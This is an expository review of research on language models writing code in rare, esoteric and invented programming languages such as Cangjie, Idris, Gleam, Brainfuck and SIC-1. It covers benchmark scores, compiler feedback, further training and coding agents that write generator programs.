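In a moderately rare language, a model can need more work to reach nearly the same final accuracy. The clearest evidence comes from GPT-5.5's first saved versions, which passed every test on 90 of the 100 problems in Python but only 73 in OCaml. By the end of the runs, it had solved 100 in Python and 97 in OCaml. A few of the first versions were only outlines, so they aren't quite equivalent to single attempts, but a benchmark that scored only those versions would have reported a gap of 17 points. This is what we would expect if feedback helps the agent correct its early errors.

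Multi-LCB also supports the inference. Its models had no feedback, and for most of them the gap appears as lower accuracy. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) reports a similar result for less common languages, where pass@1 is above 50% in most cases, while some models score close to 100% in popular languages. The comparison with the agent runs is loose because the models and problems differ.

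Multi-LCB also shows that a model doesn't always need feedback to do as well in another language as in Python. GPT-OSS did so in Rust on a single attempt, presumably because of its training. Gemma, however, still solved 22 fewer problems in OCaml than in Python even with the tests and the compiler's messages. An agent can improve its accuracy by using more tokens only if it knows the language well enough to act on an error message.

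Contest problems are also short, and their tests are unusually complete. *PolyCodeEval* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used 58 real software projects in Python, JavaScript, Java, Go and C++. Even the best system, which had the tools of a coding agent, produced only 31.0% of whole projects correctly, which leaves plenty of room for accuracy to differ between languages. Performance did vary widely between the five languages, although all of them are common. Some of that variation may be due to differences in difficulty, because each language has its own projects.

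## Languages almost absent from the training data: Cangjie, Idris and Pharo

Even OCaml is common compared with the languages in this section. Li and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Compiler-Guided Inference-Time Adaptation*, counted 2,275 GitHub repositories in Idris and 24 million in Python. Pharo has about as many repositories as Idris, and Huawei released Cangjie only in 2024. A model trained on so little of a language may get even its basic syntax wrong. Researchers have tried to supply the missing information through the prompt, the compiler and further training.

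### Cangjie with and without a grammar summary

Developers use Cangjie to write apps for HarmonyOS, Huawei's operating system. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Coding Assistants Support Emerging Programming Languages?*, built the benchmark CangjieBench by translating 248 Python tasks by hand. Of these, 164 come from HumanEval and ask for a short function, and 84 ask for a whole class, which groups several functions that share data. Six large models attempted each task once.

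Without help, GPT-5 solved 4.8% of the tasks, and the best of the six models, Kimi-K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot, solved 15.3%. About 84% of the failures came from using another language's syntax, such as Python's `if x > 0:`, where Cangjie requires parentheses around the condition. The few programs that compiled usually passed their tests, so the models' main difficulty was writing valid Cangjie rather than solving the problems.

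Cheng and colleagues compared several remedies. One was to add a 2,146-token grammar summary to every prompt. Another was retrieval, in which a keyword search picks three passages to add to the prompt. They tried this with the official documentation and with public Cangjie code. Finally, they ran coding agents that could read the documentation and use the compiler.

| Help | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2 | Qwen3-Coder |
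|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 15.3% | 2.8% |
| Grammar summary | 50.4% | 40.7% | 33.9% |
| Retrieved code | 33.9% | 23.0% | 16.5% |
| Retrieved documentation | 26.2% | 23.8% | 14.1% |
| Agent (better of two for Qwen3-Coder) | 66.9% | 31.9% | 21.4% |

The summary helped every model more than retrieval did, although the code collection contained about 30,000 functions. The search often returned the wrong passages. For a task about the prefixes of a string, it found the documentation for array lists, and the model then called a `substring` function that Cangjie doesn't have. A search based on the task description is also unlikely to return the rule about parentheses, which almost every program needs.

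With the summary, foreign-syntax errors fell from roughly 1,190 to 280 across all six models. Library errors, such as calls to functions that don't exist, rose from about 175 to 330, presumably because many of these programs would previously have failed on syntax first.

Only GPT-5 did better as an agent than with the summary alone. The other two models solved fewer tasks with a compiler and the full documentation than in a single attempt with a few pages of grammar. This is evidence against the simplest form of the feedback explanation, that access to tools is enough to close the gap.

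### When a Python solution lowers the score

Cheng and colleagues also ran every task with a correct Python solution in the prompt, so the model only had to translate it. When this solution was added to a prompt with the grammar summary, GPT-5's score on the HumanEval functions fell from 64.0% to 44.5%. The share of its programs that compiled fell slightly further, from 67.1% to 45.1%. The researchers call this negative transfer, meaning knowledge of one language causes errors in another. In their account, the Python text leads the model to use Python idioms that the Cangjie compiler rejects.

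No other model lost nearly as much. Across the 24 combinations of model and prompting method, adding the Python solution lowered the overall score in ten, raised it in eleven and made no difference in three. Many of the changes were only two or three percentage points, which could be chance because each task was attempted only once. Eight of the ten falls occurred when the prompt already contained the grammar summary or Cangjie code. Without any Cangjie material, hardly any programs compiled even without the Python, so adding it could not lower the score much and sometimes gave the model a useful outline.

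The error counts suggest that the Python solution did more damage through library names than through syntax. Adding it to a prompt that already contained the summary raised library errors from about 330 to 420 but left foreign-syntax errors at about 270. The summary covers the grammar but little of the standard library, so the models seem to have borrowed the missing names from Python. Among the programs that compiled, 94% passed their tests with the Python solution and 86% without it, so the solution did make the algorithm more reliable.

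Three of the four agent setups scored higher with the Python solution, and the GPT-5 agent's score rose from 66.9% to 77.0%. Cheng and colleagues attribute the gains to the extra turns, which let an agent replace Python idioms that would have remained in a single answer.

Models also borrow names when writing in better-known languages. Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2025), in *Enhancing Code Generation for Low-Resource Languages*, found models calling `push` in Julia, where the function is `push!`. They also found a safer way to use Python, which was including two examples of Python code in the prompt, each with its translation. This raised scores in R and Racket in 11 of 12 cases. Unlike a Python solution alone, these examples show how the two languages correspond.

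### GPT-5 and the Idris compiler

Idris is a functional language with dependent types, so a type can include a value, such as the length of a list. The compiler can then reject a program that might take an element from an empty list. Li and Krishnamachari gave GPT-5 all 56 Idris exercises from the practice website Exercism, apart from the introductory one. The model solved 22 in one attempt, compared with 45 of 50 in Python and 35 of 47 in Erlang, a functional language with about 33,000 repositories.

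They then separately tried several kinds of help on the exercises GPT-5 had failed. Each total in the table includes the exercises GPT-5 had already solved.

| Help | Exercises solved |
|---|---|
| None | 22 (39%) |
| Failure messages from Exercism, one or five rounds | 27 (48%) |
| Manual of GPT-5's own common mistakes | 30 (54%) |
| Idris reference manual | 34 (61%) |
| Compiler errors and failed tests, up to 20 rounds | 54 (96%) |

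(The paper also gives the number of unsolved exercises as 33, so one of its counts is off by one.)

The errors in the first attempts help explain why the compiler was so useful. Li and Krishnamachari counted 123 undefined names and 111 expressions that the compiler could interpret in more than one way, but only 11 type mismatches, so the unusual type system was not the main obstacle. A compiler message identifies the name missing from a particular program, which a manual's explanation of imports cannot do. On the hardest exercises, the model used most rounds to get the program to compile and needed few corrections after that.

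The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the messages. GPT-5 had up to 20 further attempts with the compiler but only one with each manual, and there was no test of 20 attempts without messages. Cheng and colleagues ran a similar control in Cangjie. With the grammar summary and no error messages, GPT-5 solved 96.3% of the HumanEval functions at least once in ten independent attempts. Its agent solved 84.8% and used about eight times as many tokens. This comparison favours repeated attempts, because the benchmark's tests picked out the correct program, but it still shows how much extra attempts can add. In Idris, however, GPT-5 solved no more exercises with five rounds of Exercism's messages than with one, so repetition alone probably doesn't account for the jump to 54.

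The final Idris score also isn't comparable with the Python one, because GPT-5 could revise each Idris program until it passed the tests but had only one attempt at each Python exercise. With the same chance to revise, it might have solved nearly every Python exercise too. Li and Krishnamachari add that published Exercism solutions may have been in the training data.

GPT-5's parameters did not change, so without the earlier corrections in its prompt it would start the next exercise no better at Idris than before. The ITPro headline *‘AI tools are now able to transcend their initial training’* comes from a remark by Krishnamachari, which goes too far if it means that GPT-5 learned Idris in a lasting way.

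GPT-5 also started with a much higher score in Idris than in Cangjie, probably because Idris borrows much of its syntax from Haskell. A model that already writes nearly correct programs can make better use of error messages, which may be why the weaker Cangjie agents gained so little from them.

### Training on the little code that exists

Further training can give a model lasting knowledge of a language, but a rare language has little text to train on. In *Knowledge Transfer from High-Resource to Low-Resource Programming Languages for Code LLMs* (2023), Cassano and colleagues, who built MultiPL-E, described a way to generate more. A model writes tests for a Python function, and a conventional program translates the tests into the rare language. The model then translates the function, and the researchers keep the translation only if it passes the tests. Starting from about 133,000 Python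 functions, they obtained about 40,000 in Racket and 38,000 in R.

Giagnorio and colleagues used these functions to fine-tune models, training them further on pairs of descriptions and solutions. In Racket, the smallest model they tested, with one billion parameters, improved from 7.0% to 18.1%. The largest, with 33 billion, fell from 32.5% to 28.0% with fine-tuning but rose to 36.3% with the two translation examples in its prompt. In R, it fell from 30.2% to 25.3% with fine-tuning but rose to 38.3% with two solved tasks in its prompt. The researchers suspect there was too little data to usefully update such a large model. Another possible reason is that the training code, written by a 15-billion-parameter model, was worse than what the larger model could already write.

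Generating data this way also requires a model that can already write some of the language, a problem that two 2026 papers address differently. *Selective Left-Shift* gives the model compiler and test results and lets it retry before its solution goes into the training set. On a Julia exercise about adding up the digits of a number, the model's first program failed all four tests and its second passed them all. In *CodeRise*, Wen, Chen and colleagues used the complete formal syntax of Tengo and Janet, two very rare languages, to guide a model in writing its first training examples. They then trained the model to write increasingly complex programs without the syntax in the prompt. They report significantly better results than with other prompting and training methods.

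*No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, by the three researchers who wrote the study of R and Racket, compares most of these remedies on a single model. It covers Gleam and MoonBit, which had about 2,900 and 400 GitHub repositories in July 2025. The researchers thought translation from Python wouldn't work because models could barely write either language, so they collected public code and documentation instead. The table shows pass@1 for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 227 hard tasks.

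| Help | Gleam | MoonBit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Five similar examples in the prompt | 1.3% | 5.8% |
| Retrieved documentation | 0.9% | 7.1% |
| Manual written for these tasks | 1.8% | 6.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 3.0% | 10.9% |
| Further pre-training | 12.5% | 25.9% |
| Further pre-training plus weight difference | 26.1% | 32.6% |

Further pre-training on text in the new language did better than fine-tuning largely because it could use more of the data. Whole files and documentation came to 28.3 million tokens for Gleam and 13.7 million for MoonBit. Fine-tuning could use only functions with a written description, which left 3.6 million and 0.5 million tokens respectively.

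The drawback is that further pre-training can damage a model's ability to follow instructions. The researchers therefore applied it to the base model, the version released before instruction training, and then added that ability by arithmetic. They subtracted every parameter of the original base model from the matching parameter of the published instruction-following model, and added the difference to the base model trained on Gleam:

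$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{base + Gleam}} + (\theta_{\text{instruct}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

If a parameter is 0.50 in the base model, 0.53 in the instruction-following model and 0.48 after training on Gleam, its new value is 0.51. This step needs no further training, and it more than doubled the Gleam score.

These results strongly support the scarcity explanation, since the languages and tests stayed the same and only the training changed. The final MoonBit score is close to the same model's unaided scores in Racket (33.0%) and Haskell (31.6%), but far below its 70.6% in Python. *Agnostics* (2025) cites earlier findings that seem to contradict this explanation. Showing a model more of the existing text in a low-resource language during pre-training helped only a little, and fine-tuning on that text again had almost no effect. But those models had already seen the text, while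 the Gleam and MoonBit code was probably new to Qwen. *Agnostics* instead trains models with rewards for code that runs correctly, as Wei and colleagues did for assembly.

The manual failed to help in Gleam, unlike the summary in Cangjie, but it was tested on harder tasks and with a much weaker model than GPT-5. On the easier HumanEval tasks, the manual raised Qwen's score from 6.5% to 15.6% in Gleam and from 11.0% to 32.5% in MoonBit.

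In Pharo, the form of the training examples can matter as much as the amount. The language descends from Smalltalk, which dates from the 1970s, and even `if` is an ordinary method call, as in `(x > 0) ifTrue: [ ... ]`. For *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language*, Kier, Zaitsev and colleagues (2026) trained small models to complete unfinished Pharo code in an editor, using 387,159 methods (the functions of a class) from 415 repositories. Before this training, syntax errors caused 65.6% of the models' failures.

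The most realistic of their tests that run the completed code hides everything in a statement after a random point. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder scored 45.2% on it before further pre-training and only 27.7% afterwards. Most of the gaps in that training covered complete units of syntax, so the model had probably learned to fill the wrong kind of gap. Fine-tuning on gaps like those in the test raised the score to 52.8%, slightly above the 51.5% of Anthropic's much larger Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude was still ahead when the gap was a complete unit of syntax, and its completions were closer to what programmers had written in real projects, though it may have seen those projects in training.

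Kier and colleagues spent more effort on selecting data and building a parser and tests than on the training itself. They attribute Pharo's difficulty to its unusual syntax and file format as well as to scarce data. The syntax and format may therefore account for part of the gap, but the experiment can't separate their effect from that of scarce data.

### Errors that a compiler can find

Compiler feedback works best when a model's typical mistakes prevent the program from compiling, as the undefined names in Idris and the Python syntax in Cangjie did. R doesn't check types before a program runs, so only a test could reveal the error in one R function that Giagnorio and colleagues describe. The function should have returned a list of matching strings but returned a vector, or a null value if nothing matched.

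A strict compiler can't replace tests. When GPT-5's agent wrote Cangjie classes from a description, 67.9% compiled but only 32.1% passed the tests. Cheng and colleagues list the documentation but not the tests among the agents' materials, so the agent had no direct way to find the remaining errors. With the Python solution in the prompt, slightly fewer classes compiled (65.5%), but 58.3% passed, probably because the Python code specified the required behaviour more exactly than the description.

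## Esoteric languages: near-total failure without tools, near-total success with them

Esoteric languages are rare and, unlike Idris and Cangjie, awkward on purpose. Urban Müller created the best known of them, Brainfuck, in 1993 as a challenge to build the smallest possible compiler. A Brainfuck program works on a long row of cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255, and a pointer marks the current cell. The language has eight commands. `>` and `<` move the pointer, `+` and `-` change the current cell by one, `,` reads a character into the cell and `.` prints it. `[` and `]` enclose a loop that repeats until the current cell is zero.

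### Eighty short problems in five odd languages

Sharma and Chopra released EsoLang-Bench in March 2026 and revised the paper in May. The benchmark has 80 problems in four tiers of 20. An easy problem might be to add two integers, and an extra-hard one to find the longest increasing subsequence of a list. The model has to solve each problem in Brainfuck and in four other languages:

- A Befunge-98 program is a grid of one-character commands, and execution can travel through it up, down, left or right.
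- Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks.
- Unlambda has no variables, so a program consists entirely of functions applied to other functions.
- A Shakespeare program is a play whose dialogue does the arithmetic. "A cat" is 1 and "a big big cat" is 4.

The table shows how many GitHub repositories carry each language's topic tag and the best score any of five models reached without coding-agent tools.

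| Language | Tagged repositories | Python has | Prompt only | With interpreter feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | – | 100% | – |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 340 times as many | 3.8% | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 5,500 times | 0% | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 8,000 times | 8.8% | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 27,000 times | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 62,000 times | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The tags probably overstate how common Brainfuck is, since many of the tagged projects are interpreters written in other languages. The follow-up study, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), compared numbers of files instead. It found about one Brainfuck file for every 100,000 Python files, one Befunge-98 or Whitespace file for every million, and one Shakespeare file for every ten million.

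### Scores without tools

The prompt included documentation for the language, and the models had to write the whole program in one response. In Python, GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems, and Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5 solved 79 each. In the esoteric languages, no model solved any problem above the easy tier.

Adding three worked examples to the prompt made almost no difference. Sharma and Chopra report an average gain of 0.8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, but the scores in their results table give an average gain of only about 0.25 points. An appendix lists the examples as problems from the benchmark itself, such as printing "Hello World", although the main text states that the examples reveal no solutions. If the appendix is right, a model could have solved three of the 80 problems by copying. Yet the score was below three in 20 of the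 25 combinations of model and language, and it was always zero in Whitespace. Either the list is wrong or something besides unfamiliarity hurt the scores.

Examples had helped more in earlier work. Michael Wang and colleagues tested four other unusual languages in 2025, and according to Sharma and Chopra, examples in the prompt raised accuracy in one of them, Pyth, from 16.7% to 30.8%. Sharma and Chopra attribute the gain to Pyth's closeness to Python. Pyth looks quite different because it shortens Python's operations to single characters, but a model that has learned what the operations do only has to learn their new names, whereas Brainfuck has hardly any operations that correspond to Python's.

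Interpreter feedback helped a little. The model had up to five rounds to correct its program, and in each round it saw the input, expected output and actual output or error for all six tests. GPT-5.4 went from solving two problems to five in Brainfuck and from two to nine in Befunge-98. Adding a second model to criticise the program in words did not improve results further.

The type of error also varied by language. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, only 15–20% of GPT-5.4's failures were invalid programs, while 35–60% ran but printed the wrong output. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70–100% of attempts failed before the program could start. Sharma and Chopra interpret this as a shift from logic errors to syntax errors as languages get rarer.

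The repository counts don't quite support this, because Befunge-98 has fewer tagged repositories than Whitespace. Sharma and Chopra also published a different mix of errors on their project page in March, where 93.4% of the errors in Befunge-98 and 59.2% of those in Shakespeare occurred at runtime. The design of the languages may explain the pattern at least as well as their rarity. Any text with matching brackets is a valid Brainfuck program, so a model can hardly make a syntax error. A Shakespeare program can't start unless it introduces its characters and brings them on stage correctly.

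### Rare, or simply hard?

One objection to the benchmark is that the structure of these languages may explain the low scores. Sharma and Chopra reply in an appendix with four pieces of evidence. AI systems have reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and they have found new results in mathematics and algorithms. Models also do well in Rust, which has much less public code than Python. In a test that nested mathematical functions ever more deeply, accuracy fell gradually instead of dropping suddenly to zero, as it does with the esoteric languages. Sharma and Chopra conclude that scores collapse only when a language is both difficult and nearly absent from the training data.

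The argument from mathematics doesn't address whether Brainfuck is hard to write, which is still in dispute. The Python scores had already shown that the models could solve these 80 problems. The comparison with Rust doesn't settle the dispute either, because Rust's designers tried to make it usable. Sharma and Chopra themselves rank deliberately exotic syntax as a more important cause of difficulty than the lack of training data. They also concede that proof would require an artificial language whose complexity stays constant while the amount of training on it varies.

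A comparison with Idris also suggests that scarcity isn't the only cause of failure. Idris has about as many repositories as Brainfuck, yet GPT-5 solved 39% of the Idris exercises in one attempt, while no model solved more than 2.5% of the Brainfuck problems in one attempt without examples. The comparison is rough because the problems and the counting methods differ.

### The same problems with a coding agent

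The first agents did only somewhat better. In March, Sharma and Chopra tested GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, two coding agents that could run the interpreter themselves. Codex got the best result in any language, solving 11 problems (13.8%) in Brainfuck.

Three months later, Sharma and colleagues reported far higher scores for newer models. They gave each agent a short reference card for the language and let it work through the 80 problems in order in a single long session. The agent could run programs as often as it liked and keep its files between problems. It had three submissions per problem, one of which had to pass all six hidden tests. The researchers left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow.

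| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 15.0% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5.0% | 11.3% |

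Chance had little effect on these results. The researchers ran every session three times, and no score varied by more than two problems. The Kimi row is less certain because the study's settings list the identifier of an older model, Kimi K2 Thinking.

The same six models score within 6.6 points of one another on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in Python projects, but here the gap between the best and the worst is 88 points. Haiku 4.5 is about six points behind Opus 4.6 on the Python bugs, but it solves 4 Brainfuck problems while Opus solves 64.

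### The bookkeeping that a generator removes

The strongest agents mostly wrote Python programs that generated Brainfuck instead of writing Brainfuck directly. When a test failed, they corrected the Python and generated the code again. The agents' instructions did not suggest this approach, which Sharma and colleagues call metaprogramming.

Copying a number shows why a generator helps. Brainfuck has no copy command, and a loop that moves a number to another cell destroys the original. The usual solution is to make two copies and then use one of them to restore the original:

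```
[->+>+<<]>>[-<<+>>]
```

Suppose the pointer starts at cell 0, which holds 3, and cells 1 and 2 hold 0. Each pass of the first loop subtracts 1 from cell 0, adds 1 to cells 1 and 2, and returns the pointer to cell 0. After three passes, the cells hold 0, 3 and 3. The pointer then moves to cell 2, and the second loop moves the 3 from there back to cell 0, which leaves 3, 3 and 0.

The code never names a cell. Every arrow is correct only because of where the pointer was before it, and the program text doesn't show the pointer's position. If the program later needs two more cells between the original and the copy, the fragment becomes:

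```
[->>>+>+<<<<]>>>>[-<<<<+>>>>]
```

Five of the six runs of arrows have changed, and one arrow too few would make the program overwrite another number without any error message. The program's author must also remember that the pointer now ends on cell 4 instead of cell 2, because this affects the next arrow.

A small Python generator can do this counting:

```python
class BF:
    def __init__(self):
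        self.code = ""
        self.ptr = 0

    def go(self, cell):
        arrow = ">" if cell > self.ptr else "<"
        self.code += arrow * abs(cell - self.ptr)
        self.ptr = cell

    def put(self, cell, text):
        self.go(cell)
        self.code += text

    def copy(self, src, dst, tmp):
        self.put(src, "[-")
        self.put(dst, "+")
        self.put(tmp, "+")
        self.put(src, "]")
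        self.put(tmp, "[-")
        self.put(src, "+")
        self.put(tmp, "]")
```

The variable `ptr` records where the Brainfuck pointer will be, and `go` writes the arrows needed to move it to the right cell. This works because each loop ends on the cell where it began, so the position is the same however often the loop runs. `copy(0, 1, 2)` produces the first fragment and `copy(0, 3, 4)` the second. The agent can name the cells and, when the layout changes, update a few numbers in one place.

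Brainfuck also lacks ordinary numbers. The input `999` is read as three characters, each with the code 57, and no cell can hold a value above 255. To add integers such as 999 and 1, a program must store each decimal digit in its own cell, carry from one digit to the next, handle minus signs, and convert the digits back into characters. Opus 4.6 faced this difficulty on the fourth problem, adding two integers. Its first submission, 1,884 bytes long, failed. It then submitted 24,500 bytes of generated code, which passed every test.

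Sharma and colleagues describe the failed program as handwritten, but in a transcript they quote, the agent decides to write a generator as soon as it sees the problem. The failed submission there comes from its first generator, which stored each number in a single cell. Both accounts end with a 24,500-byte program, so they probably describe the same session. If the transcript is right, the decisive change was to store numbers as decimal digits instead of in single cells, which the agent could do in Python without rewriting any Brainfuck by hand.

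Opus reused the code in later problems. To compute the least common multiple of two numbers, it combined the multiplication and greatest-common-divisor routines it had written earlier. To check whether one string is a rotation of another, it rejected the textbook method, which needs a substring search it didn't have, and tried every rotation in turn. GPT-5.4 independently wrote a generator with much the same design, with a class that tracks the pointer and assigns cells to names.

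In Whitespace, Opus wrote an 84-line assembler before it attempted the first problem. It could then write commands such as `push` and `add`, which the assembler turned into spaces and tabs. This contradicts the study's project page, which lists Whitespace as a language that the agents solved without a generator. In Shakespeare, writing programs directly was practical because the code is close to English and the language has ordinary integers.

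### From 2 Brainfuck problems to 79

The two studies together give five results for GPT-5.4 on the same Brainfuck problems.

| Condition | Problems solved (of 80) |
|---|---|
| Prompt only, one attempt | 2 |
| Prompt only, any of eight attempts | 3 |
| Up to five rounds of interpreter feedback | 5 |
| Agent that must write Brainfuck directly | 29 |
| Agent that may use a generator | 79 |

The first and third rows may not describe GPT-5.4. Sharma and Chopra attributed the same scores to GPT-5.2 in the March version of their paper and to GPT-5.4 in the revision. The Gemini and Kimi scores also stayed the same while the model names changed. If the scores in the two rows belong to GPT-5.2, part of the rise to 29 comes from a better model.

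The conditions also differed in other ways. Without tools, the model had one response of at most 32,000 tokens and began every problem afresh. The agent had unlimited turns of up to 32,000 tokens each. It could also test its programs without limit, submit three times and reuse files it had saved earlier. The small gains from eight attempts and from five rounds of feedback suggest that a few extra attempts account for little of the rise, but the comparison can't separate the effects of longer work, unlimited testing and saved files.

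The comparison between 29 and 79 problems solved is cleaner, because the model and the problems were certainly the same. But Sharma and colleagues prevented the use of generators by removing the agent's shell, which it uses to run commands. Without a shell, an agent also can't run a script that tries its program on many inputs, or use Python to work out the right answers, as agents often do even on ordinary contest problems. Agents normally call the interpreter through the shell too, so it is unclear how testing worked in these runs. The difference of 50 problems therefore reflects the loss of both the generator and some other help. A better test would have kept the shell and disqualified generated programs.

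Generators probably still account for most of the difference. In a run limited to 30 interpreter calls per problem, Opus solved 13 of the 20 extra-hard problems, all 13 with generated code.

This weakens the scarcity explanation for the strongest models. GPT-5.4 had seen no more Brainfuck when it solved 79 problems than when it solved 29, and it knew the language well enough to write what amounts to a small compiler for it. It failed mainly when it had to track the pointer's position and the layout of the cells correctly over thousands of characters, as the structural explanation predicts. More Brainfuck in the training data might still have helped it write the language directly, but nobody has tested this.

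### Other host languages

Sharma and colleagues repeated the Brainfuck runs with generators written in JavaScript and in Rust. If the benefit were specific to Python, these languages should work less well.

| Generator language | GPT-5.4 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 79 | 64 |
| JavaScript | 77 | 63 |
| Rust | 79 | 55 |
| None (direct authoring) | 29 | 27 |

GPT-5.4 kept nearly all of its gain when it used JavaScript or Rust instead of Python. Opus solved nine fewer problems with Rust than with Python, which is more than the usual variation between sessions, so the choice of language may matter somewhat for a model that has more trouble with it. Opus still solved twice as many problems with Rust as it did directly. The three generators that GPT-5.4 wrote for the addition problem all read the numbers digit by digit, compare their sizes, and then add or subtract.

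### Written advice and working code

The weaker agents might have failed only because they didn't think of writing a generator. To test this, Sharma and colleagues summarised Opus's approach in a page or two of advice for the agents. The advice was to treat Python as a compiler, keep numbers as decimal digits, build reusable routines, and fix the generator instead of patching its output. In another condition, agents received both the advice and a small code library that contained no solutions to the benchmark's problems.

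| Agent | Language | No help | Advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The advice barely helped. Agents usually accepted it and wrote a generator, but the generator produced faulty code, or the agent went back to patching the Brainfuck by hand. With the library, Sonnet solved as many Brainfuck problems as Opus had. Sonnet evidently could write programs using working routines for pointers and digits, but could not build those routines reliably.

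Haiku had the same library but solved only seven. Written help did more for GPT-5 in Idris, where the reference manual supplied facts about the language that the model did not have. The agents here already had a reference card but lacked working code.

The Befunge-98 results need a different explanation, because the library for that language contained no code for generating programs. It held only a readme file and a simulator that Opus had written to check its own work. The agents already had an interpreter, yet GPT-5.4 mini solved 49 more problems with the simulator than with advice alone. The simulator may have helped because an agent could build it into its own test scripts or change it to show the stack at every step. If so, GPT-5.4 mini benefited more from better feedback than from ready-made code.

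### Larger budgets

Sharma and colleagues also tested limits of 3, 5, 15 and 30 interpreter runs per problem against unlimited runs. Opus solved more problems in Brainfuck and Befunge-98 as the limit rose. Sonnet improved in Befunge-98 but not in Brainfuck, and Haiku solved about four problems at every limit. This fits the results from Cangjie, where weaker agents also gained little from a compiler.

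The study's abstract claims that more output tokens help the stronger agents in the same way, but the researchers didn't test this. They only counted the tokens the Claude models used on the first 20 problems of existing runs. Opus solved all 20 in each language, and in Befunge-98 it used about half as many tokens as Sonnet. The counts do show that Opus didn't do better by writing more. Once it had a working library, it needed fewer tokens for each further problem.

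All six models in the agent study date from the spring of 2026 or earlier, so its low scores are a poor guide to what small or open models could do by the end of the year. GPT-5.4 already scored close to the maximum on the public problems in every language except Unlambda, which left later models little room to improve. Sharma and Chopra also published the hidden tests with the dataset, so newer models may have seen them in training. The first update, scheduled for 1 November 2026, was to add at least 40 new private problems and rerun every model. Scores on those problems would be better evidence of how well newer models handle an unfamiliar language.

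## Invented instruction sets learned from a manual

Models have had some chance to learn Brainfuck before a test, since people have been writing it since 1993, but they have much less to learn from for the machine language of a small puzzle game. In *ISA-Bench*, Pola, Majumdar and Balasubramanian (2026) built 92 tasks from five games in which the player programs a fictional machine. They put the machine's manual in the prompt and asked 14 open models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, to write the programs.

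### Five fictional machines

- SIC-1 (31 tasks) has a single instruction and 256 bytes of memory.
- A Human Resource Machine program (36 tasks) takes values from an input belt and puts results on an output belt. It has 11 instructions and one register.
- TIS-100 (7 tasks) is a grid of 12 tiny processors that run at the same time and pass values to their neighbours. Each has room for 15 instructions.
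- In MHRD (8 tasks), the model describes a circuit made of NAND gates. A NAND gate outputs 0 only if both its inputs are 1.
- A BOX-256 program (10 tasks) draws a picture on a grid of 256 cells, which also store the program. Its instructions show up as coloured pixels, so it has to erase or hide them to match the target exactly.

A parser checks the syntax of each program, and a simulator then runs it on test cases. After a failure, the model receives the error message or the expected and actual outputs, and it has up to five attempts in total.

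### Adding two numbers by subtraction

SIC-1 has one instruction, `subleq A, B, C`. The processor subtracts the number in cell B from the number in cell A, stores the result in A, and jumps to C if the result is zero or negative. If the programmer leaves out C, the processor always goes on to the next instruction. According to Esolang's *SIC-1 Assembly Language*, a wiki page about the game, reading the cell `@IN` fetches the next input, and writing to `@OUT` prints a number. Reading `@OUT` gives zero.

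The machine can't add, but subtracting a negative number has the same effect:

$$a + b = 0 - \big((0 - a) - b\big)$$

The game's author, jaredkrinke, in *SIC-1*, gives a program that uses this to add pairs of inputs for as long as they arrive. With new labels and added comments, it looks like this:

```
@again:
subleq @neg, @IN            ; take away the first input
subleq @neg, @IN            ; take away the second input
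subleq @OUT, @neg           ; print 0 minus the result
subleq @neg, @neg, @again   ; reset to 0 and start over

@neg: .data 0               ; a cell that starts at 0
```

With the inputs 3 and 5, it runs as follows.

| Instruction | Calculation | `neg` afterwards | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| `subleq @neg, @IN` | 0 − 3 | −3 | |
| `subleq @neg, @IN` | −3 − 5 | −8 | |
| `subleq @OUT, @neg` | 0 − (−8) | −8 | prints 8 |
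| `subleq @neg, @neg, @again` | −8 − (−8) | 0 | jumps to the start |

The last instruction clears `neg` and always jumps, because its result is always zero. If the program jumped back without clearing `neg`, the first answer would still be right, but the next pair, say 2 and 2, would give 12 instead of 4.

The order of the operands can also cause mistakes. In descriptions outside this game, `subleq` usually subtracts the first operand from the second, but in SIC-1 it subtracts the second from the first. The experiments with altered versions of C suggest that a familiar instruction with a changed meaning could cause more errors than a new one. In one SIC-1 program that Pola and colleagues print, the model Codestral tries to read an input with `subleq @IN, @VAL`, which would work in the usual order but not in SIC-1. The program's next line uses the SIC-1 order. A single program can't show how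 common this mistake is.

Addition is among the easiest SIC-1 tasks. The hardest tasks require a program that reads another `subleq` program as text and executes it.

### Fifty-six tasks out of 92

Google's Gemma 4 31B solved the most tasks, with 56 (60.9%). Qwen3 32B came second with 29, and nine of the 14 models solved less than a quarter. The table combines the results of all the models.

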